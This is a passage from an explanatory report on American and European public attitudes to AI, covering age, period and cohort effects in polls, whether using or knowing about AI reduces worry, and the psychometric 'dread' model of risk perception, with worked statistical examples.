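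Interviewing the same people repeatedly can, however, show whether a group's members changed their minds or different people joined it, and how many changed. If concern in a group rises by 8 points, 8% of its members may have become concerned while nobody else changed their mind, or 30% may have become concerned while 22% stopped being concerned. The second case would suggest that many people have no settled view of AI.

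With three or more interviews, researchers can also check whether a change lasts. A man who says he is more concerned than excited, then equally both, then more concerned again may just have hesitated over the options. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, tested this on 183 questions about attitudes and behaviour and found that most of the change between interviews was short-lived or measurement error. Lasting change was somewhat more likely among young people and on high-profile issues. AI is now a high-profile issue, so young people's views of it are more likely than most to have really changed.

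Pew may be able to compare answers from different years for panel members who took part more than once, but its published figures only compare age groups.

### Why Pew now avoids generation labels

Newspapers often skip these difficulties by describing young people's views as those of "Generation Z". Pew Research Center used to publish a lot of research comparing generations, but decided in 2023 to do so only when it has data on them at similar stages of life. It wants to know whether young adults today differ from young adults in the past, which usually takes decades of comparable surveys to establish. Even Pew's older surveys are often unsuitable, because it used to interview people by telephone and now surveys them online, where they answer many questions differently.

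Pew also warns against mistaking a period effect for a generational one. The Watergate scandal reduced trust in government at all ages, so it would be wrong to attribute later differences in trust to its particular effect on one generation. Differences in political views linked to race and ethnicity can also be mistaken for generational ones, because younger Americans are more racially and ethnically diverse.

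Generation labels are rather arbitrary. Cohen complained in *Open letter to the Pew Research Center on generation labels* that Pew's five generations span 18, 19, 16, 16 and 16 years and have nothing to do with generations in families. Many people also don't identify with their label. In a 2015 Pew survey, only 40% of the adults classed as Millennials considered themselves Millennials. A label can also hide differences within a generation. Pew notes in its advice to readers that many good surveys during the Vietnam War found young Americans more supportive of the war than older people were, although campus protests left the impression that young people opposed it.

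Cohort effects may still exist. Pew lists the arrival of AI among the historical advances that can fundamentally change people's lives, often affecting the youngest first. But the Quinnipiac poll's breakdown by generation comes from a single month in 2026, so it can't show whether Generation Z's views of AI are particular to that generation or typical of people in their twenties.

### What Pew's yearly figures rule out

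Pew has asked its question about concern and excitement for only five years, which is too short for a full cohort analysis. Its age groups also span unequal numbers of years, which Fosse and Winship caution can create false cyclical patterns. But the yearly figures that McClain and Park published are still informative because the trends change sharply in places. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of each age group who were more concerned than excited.

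| Age | 2021 to 2023 | 2023 to 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 18–29 | +11 | +13 |
| 30–49 | +14 | +3 |
| 50–64 | +18 | −12 |
| 65 and over | +18 | −2 |

The first column looks like a period effect. Concern rose sharply in every age group, and nearly all of the rise came between 2022 and 2023, too fast for ageing or the arrival of new cohorts to explain. The most obvious candidate is the spread of chatbots after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, though the timing alone doesn't prove it. The rise was 7 points larger among the oldest than among the youngest, but a difference of that size could be due to chance if the margins of error were similar to those of 2025.

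Since 2023 the age groups' views have moved in different directions. The changes among people under 30 and people aged 50 to 64 are 25 points apart, about three times what chance would plausibly produce. An event that affected everyone equally can't explain this, and neither can a stable effect of age, which would have kept the gap between the groups the same.

Could the under-30 group have changed simply because its members did? About a twelfth of it is new each year, as 18-year-olds come in and 29-year-olds leave. Suppose that the people who stay don't change their minds, and that those who leave are no different from those who stay. If a fraction *r* of the group is new and its concern has gone from *c* to *c* + *d*, the share of newcomers who are concerned must be

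$$c + \frac{d}{r}$$

Concern among adults under 30 rose from 47% in 2025 to 55% in 2026. About one-twelfth of this group is replaced each year as people turn 18 and others turn 30. For replacement alone to explain the rise, the newcomers would need to be 47 + 8 × 12 = 143% concerned, which is impossible. Replacement could explain more of the change over longer periods, when more of the group is replaced.

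| Period | Concern among under-30s | Share of the group that is new | Concern needed among newcomers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 to 2026 | 47% to 55% | 1/12 | 143% |
| 2024 to 2026 | 39% to 55% | 2/12 | 135% |
| 2023 to 2026 | 42% to 55% | 3/12 | 94% |
| 2021 to 2026 | 31% to 55% | 5/12 | 89% |

Even over five years, almost nine in ten newcomers would have to be more concerned than excited. This is possible, but it would be a remarkably large difference between people born only a few years apart.

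Sampling error weakens the result for the past year alone. The measured rise of 8 points has a margin of error of 6.3 points, so the true rise could be less than 2 points, and only about 67% of newcomers would need to be concerned to account for it. The comparison with 2024 is stronger. With a similar margin of error, the true rise could be as small as about 10 points rather than the measured 16, but about 97% of newcomers would still need to be concerned.

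The assumption about the people who leave may also be wrong. If the departing 29-year-olds were less concerned than the rest of the group, their leaving would raise its level of concern. But even if none of those who left in the past year were concerned, 96% of the newcomers would have to be concerned to produce the whole rise. A more believable gap of 20 points between newcomers and leavers would add less than 2 points a year, so most of the rise must have come from young people changing their minds.

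Replacement alone also can't explain why concern among people aged 50 to 64 fell from 59% to 47%. About a fifth of that group is new since 2023, so the share of newcomers who are concerned would have to be −1%, which is impossible. The newcomers came from the 30-to-49 group, where concern was 48% in 2023, so replacement would lower the figure by only about 2 points. Many people in their fifties and early sixties seem to have become less concerned, while many people in their twenties became more so.

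This suggests a period effect that differs by age. Something happened, or became noticeable, that worried young adults more than older ones, and a worsening job market for beginners is one candidate. *The Age-Period-Cohort-Interaction Model for Describing and Investigating Inter-Cohort Deviations* (2019) argues that this is how we should think of cohort effects in general. On this view, the usual model goes wrong by assuming that age, period and cohort have separate effects that simply add up. The algebra gives some support to this. If worry depends on the square of a person's year of birth, then, because *C* = *P* − *A*,

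$$C^2 = P^2 - 2AP + A^2$$

and the middle term is a product of age and period. In other words, a cohort effect with a bend in it looks like the times affecting different ages differently. For the first few years, then, "recent events have worried the young most" and "a worried cohort is forming" may be two descriptions of the same thing. What separates them is whether the worry lasts.

The survey described in *Support for AI Development* (Jones, 2024) has found a similar split. It has asked a new group of 11 Americans each day since April 2024 whether they support further development of AI, and an updated version covers 8,551 people up to May 2026. Average support rose until about April 2025 and then began to fall. The decline over the whole period was steeper among the young. On a scale from −3 to +3, each extra decade of age made the yearly change 0.092 points less negative, or nearly 0.4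 points a year between a 25-year-old and a 65-year-old. Older people were more supportive than younger ones only towards the end of the series, which again is hard to explain by a fixed effect of age.

Jones recruited respondents through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, so they were less representative than Pew's. Only about 5% were 65 or over. This may partly explain why average support for AI development fell in Jones's data while concern in Pew's national figures stayed flat, although support and concern are also different attitudes.

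No published study appears to formally separate age, period and cohort effects in attitudes to AI. The closest may be a study of attitudes to robots, *Are robots becoming unpopular?* (Gnambs and Appel, 2019), which used surveys of 80,396 people in 27 European countries in 2012, 2014 and 2017. General views of robots worsened by about a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how much people's answers vary), and views of robots as assistants at work by three tenths. Age made almost no difference, with general ratings changing by less than 1% for every 10 years of age.

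Gnambs and Appel included age and survey year in their analysis but not year of birth. Their estimate of the age effect is therefore α − γ, the age slope minus the cohort slope. It would be close to zero if neither age nor birth cohort mattered, but also if people became warier of robots as they aged and those born later were warier to begin with, by a similar amount per year. They also didn't interview the same people twice, so they couldn't tell how many individuals had changed their minds.

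### Will today's young adults stay worried?

The best reason to expect a lasting effect is the impressionable years hypothesis, which holds that people's attitudes change easily in late adolescence and early adulthood, and much less afterwards. Krosnick and Alwin (1989), in *Aging and Susceptibility to Attitude Change*, tested it with American election studies that had interviewed the same people more than once between 1956 and 1980. They found that susceptibility to change dropped soon after early adulthood and stayed low, which supports the hypothesis and contradicts a rival theory that people become gradually more resistant to change throughout their lives. People aged 66 to 83 did give less consistent answers over time, but Krosnick and Alwin traced this to random error in the answers.

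It is unclear how far this applies to AI. Krosnick and Alwin studied political attitudes, which people can pick up from their families and reinforce at every election. Few people had firm views about AI before 2022, so older adults may have been forming their first real opinions at the same time as the young. Concern also dropped considerably among people aged 50 to 64, whose attitudes are supposed to have settled. And if young people's views change easily, they may change again before they settle. A 22-year-old who became worried in 2025 still has several impressionable years left, and might worry less after finding a good job.

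Later surveys could partly settle this question. People aged 18 to 29 in 2026 will be 28 to 39 in 2036, and their level of concern, and that of the young adults who replace them, should differ depending on whether the cause is age, birth cohort or the times.

| Cause of the recent rise | People aged 28–39 in 2036 | People aged 18–29 in 2036 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stage of life | No more worried than other people in their thirties | Unusually worried for the times |
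| Lasting effect on a birth cohort | Still unusually worried for their age | Depends on their own experiences |
| Temporary reaction to events | No longer unusual | Not unusual |

The identification problem limits what even these surveys can show. If worry rose in a straight line with birth year, some mixture of age and period effects could explain the pattern as well as a cohort effect could. But if people born between about 1997 and 2008 were more worried than those born just before and just after them, and this remained true as they all aged, a cohort effect would be the natural explanation.

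Pew's current age groups are too wide to show such a hump for a long time. About a twentieth of the 30-to-49 group is replaced each year, so by 2031 people now under 30 will make up a quarter of it. If they stayed 4 points more concerned than the rest of the group, as they are now, they would raise its overall figure by only 1 point, well within the margin of error of about 3 points. Results by year of birth, or repeated answers from the same panel members, could show a lasting effect much sooner.

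## Do people who know or use AI more worry less?

Contact with AI is supposed to reassure people by making it seem less strange and easier to understand. Gottfried and colleagues found in Pew's February 2026 survey that young Americans have more contact with AI than older Americans do by most measures. All figures are percentages.

| Age | Have heard a lot about chatbots | Use chatbots | Use chatbots daily | Extremely or very confident using chatbots |
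| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18–29 | 66 | 66 | 31 | 31 |
| 30–49 | 52 | 61 | 34 | 23 |
| 50–64 | 35 | 42 | 19 | 12 |
| 65 and over | 20 | 23 | 7 | 6 |

Part of the age gap in confidence exists because fewer older people use chatbots. Adults under 30 are about five times as likely as those 65 and over to be extremely or very confident, but among chatbot users they are less than twice as likely (about 47% versus 26%).

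None of these measures tests what people know. Someone can use a chatbot every day without knowing how it works, or understand it well and never use it. Asking whether people have heard of AI hardly distinguishes them any more, since over nine in ten adults in every age group have. People who have heard a lot about AI could have heard a lot about its dangers.

### People who feel they know a lot

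Quinnipiac University asked Americans in its March 2026 poll how much they felt they knew about AI. The table shows their other answers by self-rated knowledge, as percentages. The last three columns are about AI's effect on their daily lives.

| Self-rated knowledge | Very concerned | Very or somewhat excited | More harm than good | More good than harm | No opinion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
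| A great deal | 50 | 44 | 54 | 40 | 5 |
| A good amount | 39 | 44 | 53 | 40 | 8 |
| Just some | 35 | 37 | 55 | 33 | 13 |
| Hardly anything | 31 | 12 | 61 | 22 | 17 |

People who say they know a great deal about AI are the most likely to be very concerned about it, but slightly less likely than those who say they know hardly anything to expect more harm than good. Both can be true because the first question measures how strongly people worry about AI in general, while the second measures the balance of harm and good they expect in their own lives. An accountant who finds AI useful every day might expect it to do her more good than harm and still be very worried about what it could do to the world.

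People who feel they know more about AI are also more likely to have an opinion, and they are more divided than the "more harm" column suggests. Compared with people who say they know hardly anything, those who say they know a great deal are 18 points more likely to expect more good and 12 points less likely to have no opinion. Among people who gave an opinion, 73% of those who say they know hardly anything expect more harm, compared with 57% of those who say they know a great deal.

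These groups are fairly small, with roughly 265 and 195 people if the sample matches the published percentages. The 19-point difference in strong concern has a margin of error of about 11 points, so it is probably real. The 7-point difference in expected harm has a similar margin, so it could be due to chance, but the 16-point difference among people with an opinion is larger than its margin of about 12.

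Age alone seems unlikely to explain why people who feel knowledgeable are more concerned. Generation Z and Millennials are the most likely to say they know a great deal (22% and 21%, against 3% of the Silent Generation), but the share who are very concerned ranges only from 31% to 39% across generations. If knowledge made no difference within a generation, every row of the table would fall within that range, because each row is a mixture of generations. The 50% figure is well above it, even allowing for a margin of about 9 points.

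It is still unclear whether worry or feeling knowledgeable comes first. Worried people may read more about AI and come to feel they know a lot, and people with strong opinions may be readier to claim knowledge. People who feel knowledgeable don't seem especially worried that AI gives wrong answers. Only 25% of those who say they know a great deal about AI say they can hardly ever trust information from it, compared with 44% of those who say they know hardly anything.

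### What tests of AI knowledge predict

The relationship with fear reverses when researchers test people's knowledge of AI instead of asking them to rate it. Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, gave people multiple-choice tests on subjects such as how AI works and where companies use it. In a study of 1,000 people, those with lower scores were more afraid of AI's impact on humanity. They also thought AI was less capable, but were more interested in using it.

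In another study, of 401 people, lower scorers reported using tools such as chatbots and image generators more often over the previous six months. Using AI more therefore doesn't necessarily mean knowing more about it, and fear doesn't necessarily keep people away from it.

Tully and colleagues think the explanation is that people who don't know how AI works are more likely to find it almost magical, and to feel awe, when it does something that seems to require human qualities, such as judging whether a joke is funny. To test this, they asked 1,006 people about using AI either for tasks of that kind or for tasks that people readily associate with machines. People who scored lower on knowledge of AI were keener than higher scorers to use it for the human-seeming tasks, but less keen to use it for the others.

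The link between literacy and fear is less certain than the result of the experiment on tasks, because Tully and colleagues measured people's literacy but didn't change it. Other differences between high and low scorers could explain why one group was more afraid. Still, these results are a reason to doubt that Quinnipiac's figures prove learning about AI makes people worry, since people who feel they know a lot about AI may differ from people who actually do.

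### Why group averages can mislead

Tamilla Triantoro, a business professor at Quinnipiac, said of younger Americans that "AI fluency and optimism here are moving in opposite directions". This is a fair description of the generations, but it doesn't show that becoming fluent with AI makes a person pessimistic, because the young people who use AI most may not be the ones who worry most. Inferring something about individuals from a pattern across groups is known as the ecological fallacy.

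In an invented example, a country has three age groups of 1,000 people each, and in every group AI users are 10 percentage points less likely to worry about AI than non-users.

| Age group (invented) | Share who use AI | Worried users | Worried non-users | Worried overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Young | 80% | 55% | 65% | 57% |
| Middle-aged | 50% | 40% | 50% | 45% |
| Old | 20% | 30% | 40% | 38% |

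The young use AI most and worry most, although users worry less than non-users at every age. To see why, let *N* be the share of non-users in a group who worry, *u* the share of the group who use AI, and *d* the difference in worry between users and non-users. The overall share who worry, *W*, is then

$$W = N + d\,u$$

and the gap between young and old is

$$W_{\text{young}} - W_{\text{old}} = (65 - 40) + (-10)(0.8 - 0.2) = 25 - 6 = 19$$

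Something other than AI use, perhaps poor job prospects, makes young people 25 points more worried, and their greater use of AI offsets only 6 of those points. A poll that ignored age would also be misleading. In the country, 700 of the 1,500 users and 700 of the 1,500 non-users are worried, so AI use would appear to make no difference.

The same overall figures could also arise in a country where users worry more than non-users, so averages for age groups can't show whether chatbots reassure Americans. Comparing users with non-users of the same age is much better, though the two groups may still differ in other ways.

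Chatbot use alone probably doesn't explain young people's pessimism about AI. In Pew's data, adults aged 30 to 49 are about as likely to use chatbots daily as adults under 30, but 39% of the older group expect AI to harm society, compared with 48% of the younger group.

Changes over time suggest the same conclusion. The figures below are percentage-point changes between 2024 and 2026 in Pew's results on chatbot use and on the share of people who are more concerned than excited.

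| Age | Use chatbots | More concerned than excited |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 18–29 | +11 | +16 |
| 30–49 | +20 | +4 |
| 50–64 | +17 | −9 |
| 65 and over | +11 | 0 |

Chatbot use grew more among people aged 50 to 64 than among young people, yet the older group became less concerned. Even if every new user under 30 had gone from unconcerned to concerned, that would account for only about 11 points of the 16-point rise in that group's concern. These comparisons are rough because in 2024 Pew asked only people who had heard of chatbots whether they used them, and worded the question slightly differently. Young people who already used chatbots may also have become more worried as they used them more.

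### Users may have been less worried to begin with

Studies of individuals often find that people who use AI view it more favourably, at least for some purposes. In *Adopting AI*, Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues (2023) analysed American surveys of 1,000 people each from 2018 and 2020, before chatbots became popular. The 2020 survey scored familiarity with AI from 0 to 5, based on whether people used AI at home or work, whether they thought of themselves as using algorithms when a service recommended films or music, and their answers to two knowledge questions.

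People who scored high on a measure of AI use and knowledge were 6% to 10% more supportive of self-driving vehicles, autonomous surgery and automated cyber defence. They were no more or less supportive of autonomous weapons. When Horowitz and colleagues analysed use and knowledge separately, reported use accounted for most of the pattern. The knowledge questions did not predict support, but the researchers suspect the questions were too hard; only three people got the top score.

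According to the paper's subtitle, familiarity breeds "both trust and contempt". The contempt is for machines that take over tasks people are used to doing themselves. This is useful for predicting when contact with AI should put people off. A young copywriter, for example, might like using a chatbot to plan a holiday but resent it at work.

But the evidence for contempt is weaker than the evidence for trust. People with a driving licence were slightly less supportive of self-driving vehicles than people without one (2.37 against 2.52 on a four-point scale), but the difference could be due to chance. People who had used ride-hailing apps were much more supportive than those who hadn't (over 60%, against 42%). Horowitz and colleagues suggest this is because app users were already accustomed to letting someone else drive.

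People who use AI may like it more because worried people avoid it. Schwesig, Brich and colleagues found in *Using artificial intelligence (AI)?* that people's perceptions of AI's risks and opportunities predicted their willingness to use it. Stephany and Duszynski (2026) make a similar argument about gender in *Women Worry, Men Adopt?*, using British surveys of 9,172 people from 2023 and 2024. They found that 20.9% of men and 15.5% of women used generative AI (AI that produces text, images and so on) for personal purposes at least weekly. Among people who thought AI endangered mental health, the gap between men and women was 16.8 points.

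Stephany and Duszynski think women's use of AI depends more than men's on whether they see it as harmful to society, and regard this as a reasonable response to real risks. Their statistical models give some support for this difference. Among adults aged 18 to 35, perceived risk was the second most important predictor of frequent use for women but only the fifth for men. However, the surveys sampled different people each year, so they can't show whether the worry or the non-use came first.

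One of their results also suggests that worry doesn't keep everyone from using AI. Among people who both saw a risk to mental health and said they understood AI well, men were 45.7 points more likely than women to be frequent users. This means at least 45.7% of the men in that group were frequent users, over twice the share among men in general. The exact figure may be unreliable, because it is the largest difference among many comparisons and may come from a small number of people.

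The best evidence on whether AI use or lower worry came first is from Denmark, where researchers happened to survey people about AI in healthcare shortly before ChatGPT's release. Isaksen, Schaarup and colleagues (2025), in *Changes in public perception of artificial intelligence in healthcare*, followed up 5,899 of those people in 2024, when 1,195 of them had used ChatGPT. The percentages below come from the study's unweighted counts.

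| View of AI in healthcare | Later users, 2022 | Later users, 2024 | Non-users, 2022 | Non-users, 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Benefits outweigh risks | 62 | 56 | 35 | 29 |
| Benefits equal risks | 17 | 20 | 19 | 19 |
| Risks outweigh benefits | 3 | 7 | 3 | 7 |
| Don't know | 19 | 17 | 43 | 45 |

Before ChatGPT existed, people who would later use it were already 26 percentage points more likely than those who would not to see mainly benefits in AI. Two years later the gap was the same size, because the share seeing mainly benefits had fallen by about 6 points in both groups. A survey from 2024 alone would have shown the same gap, which readers might have wrongly attributed to using ChatGPT.

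Isaksen and colleagues nevertheless conclude that using ChatGPT improved some people's views. Among people who were unsure in 2022, 29% of those who later used ChatGPT came to see mainly benefits, compared with 14% of those who didn't. A large difference remained after accounting for age, sex, education and diabetes. But people who answer "don't know" can still lean one way, and those curious enough to try ChatGPT probably already leaned towards seeing benefits. That could produce the same result even if using ChatGPT didn't change anyone's views.

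There is somewhat stronger evidence that using ChatGPT helps people form an opinion, since the share who were unsure fell slightly among users and rose slightly among everyone else. But the participants were 65 on average, about half had diabetes, and only 13% of the users said they used ChatGPT often, so the study is little guide to young people who use it every day.

How attitudes change as people come to rely on AI is less clear. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) followed 114 people for over a year and found that they felt more dependent on AI while both their positive and negative attitudes towards it weakened. This is what we would expect if AI were becoming ordinary to them. Young Americans as a group have also become less excited about AI, but they have become more concerned. The 2026 study was small and had no comparison group, so something other than dependence may have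 changed people's attitudes.

### Experiments that gave people AI to use

Random assignment avoids the problem of people choosing for themselves whether to use AI. In July 2023, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024), in *Rage Against the Machine?*, randomly told 1,041 working-age British adults to use or not use ChatGPT for three writing and reading tasks. People told to use ChatGPT were 7 to 10 points less likely to call AI a serious threat to humanity or to want the government to limit it, although the researchers had predicted that using it would make people more negative about AI.

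However, people who used ChatGPT were no less likely to fear losing their own job to technology, though few in either group expected that to happen within five years. Using ChatGPT also increased support for government training programmes. Haslberger and colleagues suggest that people came to see AI as good for themselves but disruptive for others.

This is the strongest evidence that using AI can reduce worry, but it has limits. People answered the questions in the same half-hour session as the tasks, so it is unclear whether the effect lasted even a week. Everyone already had a ChatGPT account, although 23% said they never used it. The tasks also suited ChatGPT well, and most people who used it found it useful, a very different experience from seeing an employer replace a colleague with a chatbot.

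A smaller experiment found a narrower effect. In April 2023, Schmidt, Bersch and colleagues had some of their 220 participants chat briefly with a chatbot (*First interactions with generative chatbots shape local but not global sentiments*, 2025). The chat made them less afraid of the chatbot itself and of AI in familiar areas such as medicine, but not of AI in more abstract or speculative areas. It didn't change their hopes for AI.

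Longer contact with AI doesn't obviously have a larger effect. In *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions* (2026), 52 participants recruited at a university in Singapore talked to ChatGPT as a friend for five days and kept a journal for another five. Their general attitudes to AI were no different after the two activities.

But the design could easily have hidden a lasting effect. About half of the participants talked to ChatGPT first, and if that permanently changed their attitudes, they would have given the same changed answers after writing their journals. Only the participants who wrote their journals first could have shown a difference. The experiment also had no baseline survey.

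Experience with AI can affect people without changing their broader views of it. King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026) describes an experiment by Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv, who randomly gave over 1,500 workers either a human manager or an "AI boss" that assigned their tasks. Having an AI boss affected the workers' job satisfaction and performance, but weeks later it had made no difference to their views on governments using AI in areas such as policing and welfare, whether the experience had been good or bad. Expert commentary on AI did change their views. This doesn't contradict Haslberger and colleagues, because taking orders from an algorithm is quite different from asking a chatbot for help, but it is a reason not to assume that the effect they found lasts or extends to broader views.

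Even if it did last, national polls would barely show it. Chatbot use among American adults rose from 33% to 49% between 2024 and 2026, according to Gottfried and colleagues. If each new user became 7 to 10 points less likely to worry, the national figure would fall by

$$0.16 \times 7 \approx 1.1 \quad\text{to}\quad 0.16 \times 10 = 1.6$$

percentage points, which is less than the margin of error of a typical poll. Among adults under 30, where use rose by 11 points, the fall would be about 1 point. Concern in that group rose by 16 points over the same period, so whatever caused the rise could easily have swamped any reassurance that young people got from using chatbots.

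## Does dread explain how people judge AI?

Using AI may reassure people a little, but that can't explain why concern has risen among young Americans. Under the dread explanation, people might worry about AI because the hazard itself seems catastrophic, deadly or out of control, whatever their age and however often they use it.

### How psychologists map hazards

The psychometric paradigm grew out of the question of how much risk the public would accept from nuclear power, pesticides and other technologies of the 1970s. Chauncey Starr had tried to answer this from economic data. In *How safe is safe enough*, Fischhoff, Slovic, Lichtenstein and colleagues (1978) instead asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, to judge the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies and to rate them on nine qualities, such as how voluntary, controllable or catastrophic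 each risk was.

In *Rating the Risks* (1979), by the psychologists Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, participants gave the least risky item a score of 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so an item 20 times as risky got 200. Experts' scores closely followed the number of people each activity killed in a year, while ordinary people's scores followed it only moderately. The League's members ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of the 30 items, while the experts ranked it 20th.

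Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein report in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception* that ordinary people's estimates of annual deaths were fairly similar to the technical estimates. People seem to have meant something broader than annual deaths by "risk". Nearly 40% of respondents expected nuclear power to kill more than 10,000 people in a disastrous year, and respondents rated it at or near the extreme on almost every undesirable quality.

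Many of the nine qualities go together. Hazards that people face voluntarily, for instance, also tend to seem controllable and well known. Factor analysis is a statistical method that looks for a few underlying dimensions, called factors, that could produce such correlations. With two factors, a hazard's average rating *x* on some quality becomes

$$x = \lambda_D D + \lambda_U U + e$$

where *D* and *U* are the hazard's scores on the two factors, *e* is whatever they leave unexplained, and each λ is a loading, which measures how strongly the quality goes with the factor. If the factors are unrelated and all the scores are in standard deviations from the average, a loading is just the correlation between the quality and the factor. Here is an invented example.

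| Quality (invented loadings) | First factor | Second factor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophic | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Fatal | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| New | 0.1 | 0.8 |

A hazard that scores 2 on the first factor and 1 on the second should have a "catastrophic" rating of 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.9, which is far above average. The loadings also imply that "catastrophic" and "fatal" have a correlation of 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.72, while "catastrophic" and "new" have a correlation of only 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.17. In practice, the analyst estimates the loadings from the correlations.

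Psychologists chose the names "dread" and "unknown risk" after looking at which qualities loaded on each factor. A high score on the dread factor can therefore mean that people think a hazard would kill many people at once, even if no one worries about it.

Each hazard's two scores determine its place on a map. These are some of the examples Slovic and colleagues took from the four corners of one such map, which was based on 18 qualities.

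| | Low dread | High dread |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High unknown risk | Microwave ovens, antibiotics | Nuclear reactors, DNA technology |
| Low unknown risk | Bicycles, power mowers | Nerve gas, commercial aviation |

Dread was the more important factor. The higher a hazard scored on it, the riskier ordinary people thought it was and the more strictly they wanted governments to regulate it. Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987) argues that well-intended policies may not work unless policymakers understand these responses.

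The map also helps predict which accidents will alarm people. Slovic and colleagues asked 21 women to rate ten imaginary accidents, including a bus crash on ice that killed 27 people and a partial reactor meltdown that killed one. The women's ratings of suffering rose with the number of deaths. But how worried they expected to be over the next few days depended on how much the accident revealed about future danger, not on the number of deaths. In a second study, 78 students judged how much of a warning an accident that killed one or two people would be for each of 30 hazards. Dread and unknown risk together closely predicted their answers (a correlation of 0.92).

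If people dread AI and see it as poorly understood, even an AI failure that hurt nobody could worry them a great deal. That worry could also come from informed reasoning, since one accident can be evidence about future ones.

### Where does AI belong on the map?

The Basel Risk Norms are the largest map of this kind, with average ratings for 1,004 possible sources of risk, including AI. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024), in *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, had 1,506 people rate how risky the items were and another 2,360 rate them on nine qualities. The qualities predicted average riskiness very well, explaining about 82% of the variation even for items that the researchers had held back when fitting the model.

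The results gave less support to the map itself. One main dimension, which resembled dread, accounted for most of the variation in the nine qualities. The second explained barely more than the third, fourth or fifth. A hazard's newness and how well the people exposed to it understood it were related at least as strongly to the main dimension as to the second, so "unknown risk" didn't appear as a clearly separate factor. Hussain and colleagues suggest that two factors may oversimplify how people perceive risk.

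When the researchers combined the nine qualities with data on which words people associate with each hazard, the share of variation explained rose to 91%. Part of the improvement came from emotional associations that the standard questions hadn't fully captured.

The norms are a better guide to how the map works than to AI's current position on it. Hussain and colleagues finished collecting ratings in October 2022, just before ChatGPT's release, and American concern about AI rose sharply at every age afterward.

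It is also uncertain whether control belongs to the dread factor, which matters because loss of control is a common fear about AI. *Public health crisis as a stress test* (2026) analysed Americans' ratings of COVID-19, mpox and the vaccines against each. Catastrophic impact, fatal consequences and dread itself grouped together for all four, but lack of control and involuntary exposure formed a third factor for two of them. These results may not carry over to AI, but they are a reason to measure control separately. A person could feel that AI is beyond anyone's control without expecting it to kill people, or the reverse.

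AI may not have a single place on a map of perceived risks, because people judge its uses differently. Kieslich, Lünich and Marcinkowski (2020), in *The Threats of Artificial Intelligence Scale (TAI)*, surveyed 891 Germans about AI in lending, hiring and medicine. Respondents saw little threat in AI that recognised an illness or recommended a treatment, but were more apprehensive about AI that chose the treatment by itself. This fits the idea that control affects how threatening people find AI.

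*Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) reports a wider range still, from a survey of 1,100 German adults. Each person rated 15 of 71 short statements about what AI might do within ten years. They judged how likely each one was to come true, how risky and useful it would be, and whether it was positive or negative overall. The table gives some of the average ratings, on a scale from −100 to +100.

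| In ten years, AI… | Likely | Risky | Useful | Positive overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| is misused by criminals | 68 | 68 | −27 | −66 |
| supervises our private life | 56 | 67 | −28 | −51 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | 18 | 57 | −24 | −46 |
| destroys humanity | −20 | 42 | −29 | −43 |
| decides who gets an important financial loan | 36 | 42 | −13 | −33 |
| carries out medical diagnoses | 47 | 21 | 32 | 16 |
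| is humorous | −18 | −23 | −7 | 10 |

People rated AI destroying humanity as no riskier than AI deciding who gets a loan. This is hard to reconcile with the dread explanation, because no outcome could be more catastrophic or fatal. Respondents may have considered probability when judging risk, since on average they thought AI would probably not destroy humanity. But that wouldn't explain why they saw the end of humanity as less negative overall than criminals misusing AI, because the question asked them to assume that the event had happened.

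Perhaps many respondents couldn't take the statement seriously, or answered too quickly to picture what it described. Half of the respondents finished the survey in under ten minutes. Ratings like these are probably a decent guide to first impressions of familiar subjects such as surveillance, but not to what people think about extinction.

### How people weigh risks against benefits

Brauner and colleagues measured perceived risk, not dread, but their results show how much perceived risk contributes to people's overall opinion of AI. For this they used regression, which estimates how someone's overall rating *V* changes with the risk *R* and the benefit *B* that the person sees:

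$$V = a + b_R R + b_B B$$

*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) compared the same German adults with 119 academic AI experts. The table shows the two groups' average ratings and the weights they gave to risk and benefit.

| | Public | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average perceived risk | 35 | 19 |
| Average perceived benefit | −5 | 15 |
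| Average overall rating | −20 | −4 |
| Weight of risk | −0.36 | −0.20 |
| Weight of benefit | 0.70 | 0.62 |

Among members of the public who see the same benefit in AI, someone who sees 20 points more risk should rate AI about 7 points lower overall. Among experts, the difference would be about 4 points. Both groups gave benefit more weight than risk, so a person could come to rate AI lower because it seemed less useful, even if it seemed no more dangerous.

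The weights probably also vary between countries. *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) compared 60 Chinese and 52 German participants. The Chinese participants gave risk and benefit about equal weight, while the Germans gave benefit about twice as much weight as risk. Neither group was representative of its country.

People who see more risk in AI also tend to see less benefit. Among the German public, the correlation between the two was −0.64. One explanation is the affect heuristic, in which a general good or bad feeling about something shapes how people judge both its risks and its benefits. For example, someone who finds AI creepy may conclude that it is dangerous and not very useful, without examining either question.

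However, the correlation could have other causes. A doctor who believes that AI often misreads scans has good reason to rate it as both riskier and less useful. Someone who dislikes AI may also just mark the unfavourable end of every scale. Researchers can test for a general feeling by telling people only about a technology's benefits. If people then rate its risks lower, despite having learned nothing about them, a general feeling becomes a more likely explanation. Brauner and colleagues' survey can't provide this evidence.

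The correlation was much weaker among the experts, at −0.30. Perhaps they relied less on a general feeling, or knew of more uses of AI that are both valuable and dangerous.

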